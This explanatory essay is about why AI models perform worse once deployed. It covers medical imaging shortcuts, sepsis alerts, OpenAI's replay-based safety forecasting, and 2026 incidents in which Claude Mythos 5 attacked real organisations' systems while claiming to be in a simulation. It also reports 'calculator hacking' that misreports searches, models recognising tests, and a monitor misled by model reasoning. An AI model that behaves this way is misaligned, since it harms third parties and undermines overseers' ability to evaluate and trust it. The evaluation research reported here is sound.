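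The pooled data contained a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would therefore have

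AUC = (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. It is useless at Indiana, where every X-ray comes from the same place.

To check the explanation, the researchers resampled the training data. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well at Indiana as on held-out data. When one hospital had ten times the other's rate, held-out performance rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. A developer who compared the two versions by held-out AUC would have chosen the one with the shortcut. The Indiana results are imprecise because only about 1% of the 3,807 X-rays from there showed pneumonia. The AUC of 0.815 there has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885.

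Developers can estimate this kind of loss without outside data. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) studied 13 medical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and discharge summaries. They found that shortcuts based on how a hospital acquired its data inflated performance by up to 20% on average. Their correction brought estimates of accuracy on outside data to within 4% on average. The correction wouldn't account for other changes, such as a new hospital that defines the disease differently.

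Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined models for X-rays, skin images and eye images that used patients' demographic traits as shortcuts. Correcting for the shortcuts reduced the differences in error between demographic groups on data like the training data, but the models that did best on that data were often not the best in new settings. Models whose internal representations contained less demographic information were often fairer in those settings. Developers can measure that information before release, so it may be a better basis for choosing a model than the differences in error on data like the training data.

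### Patients whom doctors have already treated

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) found that most X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. Models that detect collapsed lungs performed far worse on patients without drains than the overall score suggested. That score mostly reflects patients already under treatment, for whom an alert matters least.

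If the same healthy patients are used for comparison, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

overall AUC = s × AUC with drains + (1 − s) × AUC without drains

Murali and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.94 for sick patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. On a test set in which 80% of sick patients have drains, its overall AUC would be 0.90, but a hospital that used it to find untreated cases would get 0.74.

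Models seem to respond to the drain itself. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), they gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the patient had the condition.

### A sepsis alert in several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes electronic health records, built a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but when Wong and colleagues tested the alert on patients in Michigan in 2021, its AUC was 0.63. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the alert would miss 67 and flag about 240 people who don't have sepsis.

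*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across tests at other hospitals. Some of this variation may come from how researchers score the alert. Epic's model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and many studies count only the highest one. If each prediction for a patient without sepsis had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 63% of such patients would get at least one false alarm over 100 predictions. A study that scores every prediction could therefore report a very different figure from one that scores each patient once, even for the same model.

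Epic later released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reported an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff still faced many false alerts.

An alert with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts when the disease is rare. Suppose an alert catches 80% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 5% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 40 of them and 95 others, so 30% of alerts are correct. In a hospital where 1% have sepsis, it flags 8 of them and 99 others, so 7% of alerts are correct. The AUC is the same in both hospitals, but nurses in the second have to check about 13 alerts for each case found, compared with about 3 in the first.

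TREWS, another sepsis alert, lost less accuracy when it moved into use. The review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists an AUC of 0.97 in internal testing and 0.88 in a prospective study, which followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals as they arrived. The chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis below one without it therefore rose from 3% to 12%. About 27% of the system's alerts were correct.

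### Where performance carried over

*Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports a model that distinguished pneumonia from normal X-rays with an AUC of 0.995 on its main data and 0.984 on a second group of patients. This is the clearest case here of a result carrying over to new patients, though it comes from a validation study, not live use. Separating pneumonia from healthy lungs may also be easier than the tasks a hospital needs help with.

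*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared four networks on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on X-rays from a hospital in Hainan. The best network on the Guangzhou data was also the best on the Hainan data for every class, but scores fell. One network's average F1 score was 0.19 lower on the Hainan data, and its F1 score for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. The Hainan hospital confirmed its diagnoses with tests for the microbe as well as X-rays and clinical signs, so stricter labels may explain part of the drop.

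A model's performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 and measured an AUC of 0.76 on one dataset and 0.67 on a later one from the same institution. To investigate the drop, they retrained and fine-tuned the network on the later data. They also redrew the original training set 200 times, which tests whether the original split was lucky, as it could be for any single held-out score.

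| System | Development result | Result elsewhere | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, two pooled sources | AUC 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana | The hospital was a shortcut for the diagnosis |
| Epic's original sepsis alert | AUC 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in Michigan | Unclear, with scoring one possible factor |
| TREWS sepsis alert | AUC 0.97 | 0.88 in prospective use | Unclear, though the review notes that it needs calibrating at each site |
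| COVID-19 X-rays | AUC 0.76 | 0.67 on later data | Unclear, with changes over time or a lucky split possible |
| Children's pneumonia, weakest transfer | Average F1 score | 0.19 lower in Hainan | Possibly stricter diagnoses |
| Pneumonia against normal X-rays | AUC 0.995 | 0.984 in a second group | Little gap to explain |

Published cases probably aren't a random sample of medical models, so the table can't show the typical drop in performance. Many models are never tested externally. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), reviewers rated several studies a high concern partly because the studies had not shown that their models worked at another hospital.

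### Replaying conversations with language models

A language model's developer has something that few hospitals have, which is a large record of how people used the previous version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. The method works as follows:

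1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying information.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

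They tested this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the two earlier releases in the comparison retrospectively.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use conversations picked because they had caused trouble before. On the 13 large changes that both methods could predict, the replays predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the usual tests for 7. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because tests on difficult conversations measure how a model handles them, not how often they occur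 in real use.

Over 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because the rates vary widely, from about 1 to more than 100 per 100,000 replies. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, which is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but not to detect a 30% increase.

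On average, the replays scored no better than a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. These were 8 of the 11 whose rates changed a lot and only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't. Replays therefore help a developer most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most.

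The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations. This keeps what users ask the same, so the remaining error must come from differences between the replay system and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the biggest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

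Some of this may be fixable. The replays had used different software from the live product, which OpenAI has since changed. Tools are a harder problem. An unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send real messages, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. In a separate experiment with coding conversations, a detector had to tell the real ending from a simulated one. It wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses.

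The forecasts apply only to the traffic they came from. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Outside researchers can't get the private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. They can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

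### When a model takes a situation for a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Let a be the rate of misbehaviour when a model thinks it is in a test, b the rate when it doesn't, and t the share of conversations it takes for a test. Then

observed rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Suppose the rate is 0.1% in conversations the model takes for tests (a) and 2% in the rest (b). If the model recognises 95% of test conversations as tests, the rate in testing is about 0.2%. If it takes only 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is 1.9%, nearly ten times higher. The arithmetic is the same as for a changed mix of groups, but here the developer can't observe which group a conversation belongs to.

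Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or a test. They also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned how its work would be overseen or graded, which they call metagaming.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
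| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming a task's scoring | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the middle column doesn't measure t. It shows that the information is available to the model, much as the background of a picture is available to an image network. Replays largely remove the cues that reveal a test, which is an advantage even when they forecast rates only roughly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, said in April 2026 that models' growing awareness of tests was one reason to interpret its sabotage results cautiously.

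In several incidents in 2026, models treated real systems as part of a test, whereas the usual concern is that a model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, the prompt described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The models then broke into real organisations' systems.

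Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic gave separate copies of the model single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to interpret each piece as a sign of a real system. Editing the record to make the simulation less plausible did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the system was real.

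AISI had a similar incident in its own testing and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026. Researchers edited a summary of the model's earlier actions to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model agreed, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the idea that the model misbehaved only because it sincerely believed nothing was real. It also means that a model's answers to questions about its conduct may poorly predict what it does.

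Replaying an incident can compare models but doesn't estimate how often the incident would happen. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's case from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These replays start after the model has reached a bad situation. In the original testing, AISI counted 10 affected runs out of 122, or about 8%. At that rate, a tester who did only ten runs would have had a 42% chance of seeing no affected runs.

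Simulated copies of an incident can be poor predictors because a model may correctly recognise them as simulations. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The ranking is probably informative, but the newer models' rate on a real system could be higher or lower than 30%. In a different scenario, based on an incident at another company, none of the eight production models tested carried out an attack, including Mythos 5. That result was clearly weak evidence about how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere.

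Anthropic also discounted a warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one with a few early exercises that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate barrier. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained on more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

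Late in training, a classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes and 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's, yet Mythos 5 scored much worse in the later tests. The two models trained on different mixes of tasks, so these percentages aren't directly comparable and would not have shown which model would do worse.

### What monitoring can measure after release

Monitoring shows the real mix of cases, which developers have to assume in every earlier test. It can also show how a rate changes over time, while a forecast made before release gives a single number. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may have contributed. Monitoring also covers long conversations in which users react to the model's replies, whereas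 the replays stopped after one reply.

Hospitals can measure how many alerts staff receive and whether staff act on them, but an alert's accuracy is harder to measure once someone has acted on it. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a false alert. Hospitals can partly avoid this by running a new model for a few months and recording its predictions without showing them to anybody.

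A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the model it monitors. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

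A random sample needs to contain about 3/p cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure that occurs at rate p. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that is about 300,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, but it would almost certainly occur in a product with hundreds of millions of conversations.

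Measuring a failure rate within a group takes many more cases than finding a single failure does. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model misses a disease in a group that makes up 1% of its patients, and 5% of that group has the disease. If the true miss rate is 40%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 patients from the group who have the disease. Finding that many in a random sample would take about 186,000 patients, which is more than nine years of admissions for a hospital that admits 20,000 a year.

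The remedy is to sample the group on purpose and then weight its result by its real share of patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a related design to audit models that interpret medical images. It samples the same combinations of diagnoses and labels for every demographic group, so a difference in scores can't come from one group having harder diseases. Both designs require a record of each patient's group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks based on patient records miss failures caused by image properties that aren't in the records.

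When nobody knows the group, a developer can use a filter to choose which cases to review. Suppose 10 of 1 million conversations contain a serious failure, and a filter flags 10,000 conversations that include 9 of them. Reviewing the flagged conversations would find those 9, while reviewing 10,000 at random would probably find none. The developer also has to check for failures the filter missed. Even if a random 10,000 of the unflagged conversations contain no failures, the rest could still contain up to about 300.

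Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.
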